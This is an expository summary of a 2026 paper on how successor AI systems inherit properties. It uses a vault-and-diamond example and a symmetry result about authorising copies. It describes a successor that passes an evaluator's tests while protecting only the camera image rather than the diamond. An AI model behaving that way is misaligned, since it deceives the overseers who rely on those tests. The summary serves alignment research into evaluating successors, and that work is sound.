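A successor that passes all the judge's tests might still lack the property the judge was testing for. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) distinguishes three things people may mean when they say a successor has inherited something. It may have the property, others may recognise it as having the property, or they may authorise it to take over its predecessor's role. A vault's owners could install a new control system that protects diamonds, conclude from their tests that it does, and put it in charge. They could also reach the same conclusion and put the system in charge when it doesn't protect diamonds.

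Shkrob models a system's history as a series of changes, such as further training or copying. At each stage, the system has a set of *continuations*, which might be circuits or dispositions, and a rule for which later ones count as descendants of which earlier ones. A continuation is "preserved" if it has exactly one descendant at every stage, "diluted" if it always has at least one and sometimes several, and "dead" if it ever has none.

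These labels describe the chosen representation of the system, and Shkrob leaves open whether a real system has kept a property such as honesty. The framework can also count two dispositions as preserved after the difference between them has disappeared. Suppose an old system had one disposition to protect the diamond and another to protect the camera's image of it. If both have the same single descendant in the new system, both count as preserved, although the new system may protect only the image. Shkrob acknowledges that the framework does not classify such mergers.

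Its main result, about authorisation, is that if two descendants occupy symmetrical places in the structure, no rule based on the structure alone can choose one and reject the other. For example, the polynomial $x^2+1$ does not factor over the real numbers but splits into $x-i$ and $x+i$ over the complex numbers. Swapping $i$ and $-i$ leaves all the arithmetic intact, so nothing in the arithmetic makes one of them "the" square root of −1. Similarly, the owners of two identical copies of a control system may put just one in charge, but they need a reason from outside the structure, such as which copy they installed first. Their choice is no evidence that the other copy is less safe.

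Owners can wrongly accept a successor or wrongly reject one. If they reject a successor that would have protected the diamond, Shkrob allows for correcting the mistake later by recognising one of that successor's descendants. But a lineage with no descendants at one stage has none at any later stage. Owners who refuse a successor they can't yet understand should therefore keep a copy so they can examine it again when they have better tests.
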